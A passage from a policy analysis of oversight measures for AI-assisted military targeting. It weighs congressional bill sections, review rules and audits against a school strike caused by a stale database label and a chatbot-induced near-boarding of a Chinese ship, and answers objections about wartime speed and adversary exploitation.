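The table below assumes that each measure had been in force before the Minab strike and the near-boarding of the Chinese ship.

| Proposal | Minab school | Chinese ship |
|---|---|---|
| House bill, section 1513 | Help explain it, or prevent it if the policy required current evidence | Uncertain coverage |
| House bill, section 1501 | Possibly expose the database fault beforehand | Expose it to other units afterwards |
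| Senate committee text | Help explain it | Help explain it, if the chatbot was covered |
| Named person and staged reviews | Prevent it only if reviewers had a separate source | Possibly prevent it |
| Hudson's stop rule | Help explain it and limit repeats | No effect, since nobody was harmed |
| Red Cross reviews and retesting | Help explain it and limit repeats | Help explain it and limit repeats |
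| Questions for Congress | Help explain it | Help explain it |
| 2023 declaration | Little effect | Little effect |

The United States launched the declaration more than two years before the strike, so the row for it is not hypothetical. The duty to verify targets was also in force, which suggests that what was missing was a procedure for carrying it out.

Staged reviews might have missed the Minab school because the proposal covers AI-generated targets, and people had probably put this site on a list years earlier. Reviewers at every stage might also have consulted the same database. In the ship case, a careful review before the report circulated could have caught the error, since officials found it when they went back to the underlying intelligence.

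Section 1501 might have helped before the Minab strike. A "systemic issue" in an AI system or a related component counts as a reportable vulnerability, so an analyst could have reported that the tool holding the 2019 note had no link to the target database. But staff who believed that Maven flagged old intelligence had no reason to report that it did not. After the strike, the department could also have argued that the AI did not cause the harm because it had only passed on a false label.

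The ship is a clearer case for section 1501, because it was a near miss and a chatbot made the mistake. Section 1513 might not have applied, since it covers systems "intended" to influence decisions about force, and an analyst may have used a general-purpose chatbot. Neither section would explicitly require a notice that AI had produced a claim, which the commanders most needed to see. Nor would either require the screen to show when someone last checked a building's use. The secretary could add both requirements under section 1513.

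Hudson's rule could not have prevented the first strike, but it might have affected later ones. By 5 March, when an initial inquiry had pointed to US forces, about 32 of the campaign's first 38 days and perhaps 10,000 of its 13,000 strikes were still to come. If outdated labels marked other schools or clinics as military sites, pausing planned attacks on fixed sites could have given staff time to find those labels. The number of such labels is unknown.

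### Objections and replies

Critics worry that these controls would slow the US military in a war with a capable rival. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, retired Air Force general David Deptula doubts that a targeting system built for counter-insurgency would suit the pace and scale of a conflict with China. Bill Bender, another retired Air Force general, supports oversight but told the magazine that the hard part will be loosening restrictions in time as the technology improves.

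Logging adds almost no delay, but reviewing every target at every stage could add much more. If four reviews took 15 minutes each, 1,000 targets would need 1,000 staff hours, or 125 eight-hour shifts, on the first day of a war. Planners can avoid most of this wartime work for fixed sites by checking them in peacetime. They could also concentrate on old entries. If 100 of the 1,000 entries were out of date and each needed one 15-minute check, the work would take 25 hours.

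Accuracy also has military value. Crootof cites research on more than 2,000 incidents, which found that misidentification caused half of the cases of civilian harm in Afghanistan. Each such mistake diverts resources from real targets. As the rate of civilian harm in special-operations missions fell, their success rate rose. This correlation is evidence against the idea that protecting civilians necessarily makes a military less effective. It does not prove that greater care caused the success, and evidence from Afghanistan is only a partial answer to Deptula.

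An enemy could try to trigger a rule that suspends a system while an allegation is reviewed. If reviewers need two days to reject each false allegation, fifteen well-timed ones could disable the system for a month. An enemy could also move civilians next to weapons in the hope that their deaths would stop the attacks, so a badly designed rule might put more people in danger.

Hudson's rule reduces this risk by requiring credible evidence and suspending the system only in comparable missions. The rule would be harder to exploit if evidence that the military had misidentified a target, rather than a number of deaths, triggered the suspension. Reviewers could first do a quick preliminary check of the evidence against the strike log and the target file. The responsible command should not judge the evidence, since it would have a reason to find it unconvincing. Commanders could still attack during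 a suspension if they verified each target from a separate source.

Switching off the software completely would increase errors during the pause if analysts make more mistakes without AI than with it. Shabibi's comparison for Somalia cannot show whether they do. Pausing only the part suspected of being faulty, such as entries that nobody has checked for two years, avoids having to settle this question.

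New duties may also produce paperwork without better decisions. One officer accountable for 1,000 strikes in an eight-hour shift would have 29 seconds for each. Investigators would know whom to question, but it might also be easier to blame that officer for a database others had neglected. Reports to Congress can list hundreds of approved systems without showing whether any reviewer has caught an error. Nobody corrected the Minab label after the Government Accountability Office's 2020 report on the target database's replacement.

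Measuring results would make it harder to comply only on paper. For example, the secretary's policy could require planted errors and random rechecks, and Congress could ask what share of the errors reviewers caught. Outside auditors would need access to the files to confirm the figures. Clark's objection that AI reasoning is almost impossible to understand matters less here, because an auditor can find a stale label or test its effect by replay without knowing how the model works internally.

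Another weakness of most of these proposals is that they apply only when AI is involved. Crootof argues that the Pentagon's process is at fault, not AI, and a stale label is just as dangerous if an officer copies it by hand. A military may also be unable to establish whether it used AI, as the spokesperson's answers about the strike that killed al-Rawi showed. Congress could avoid both problems by attaching the duties to the target file, so that every file records its sources, the date and scope of the last check, and any software used, whether or not it counts as AI.
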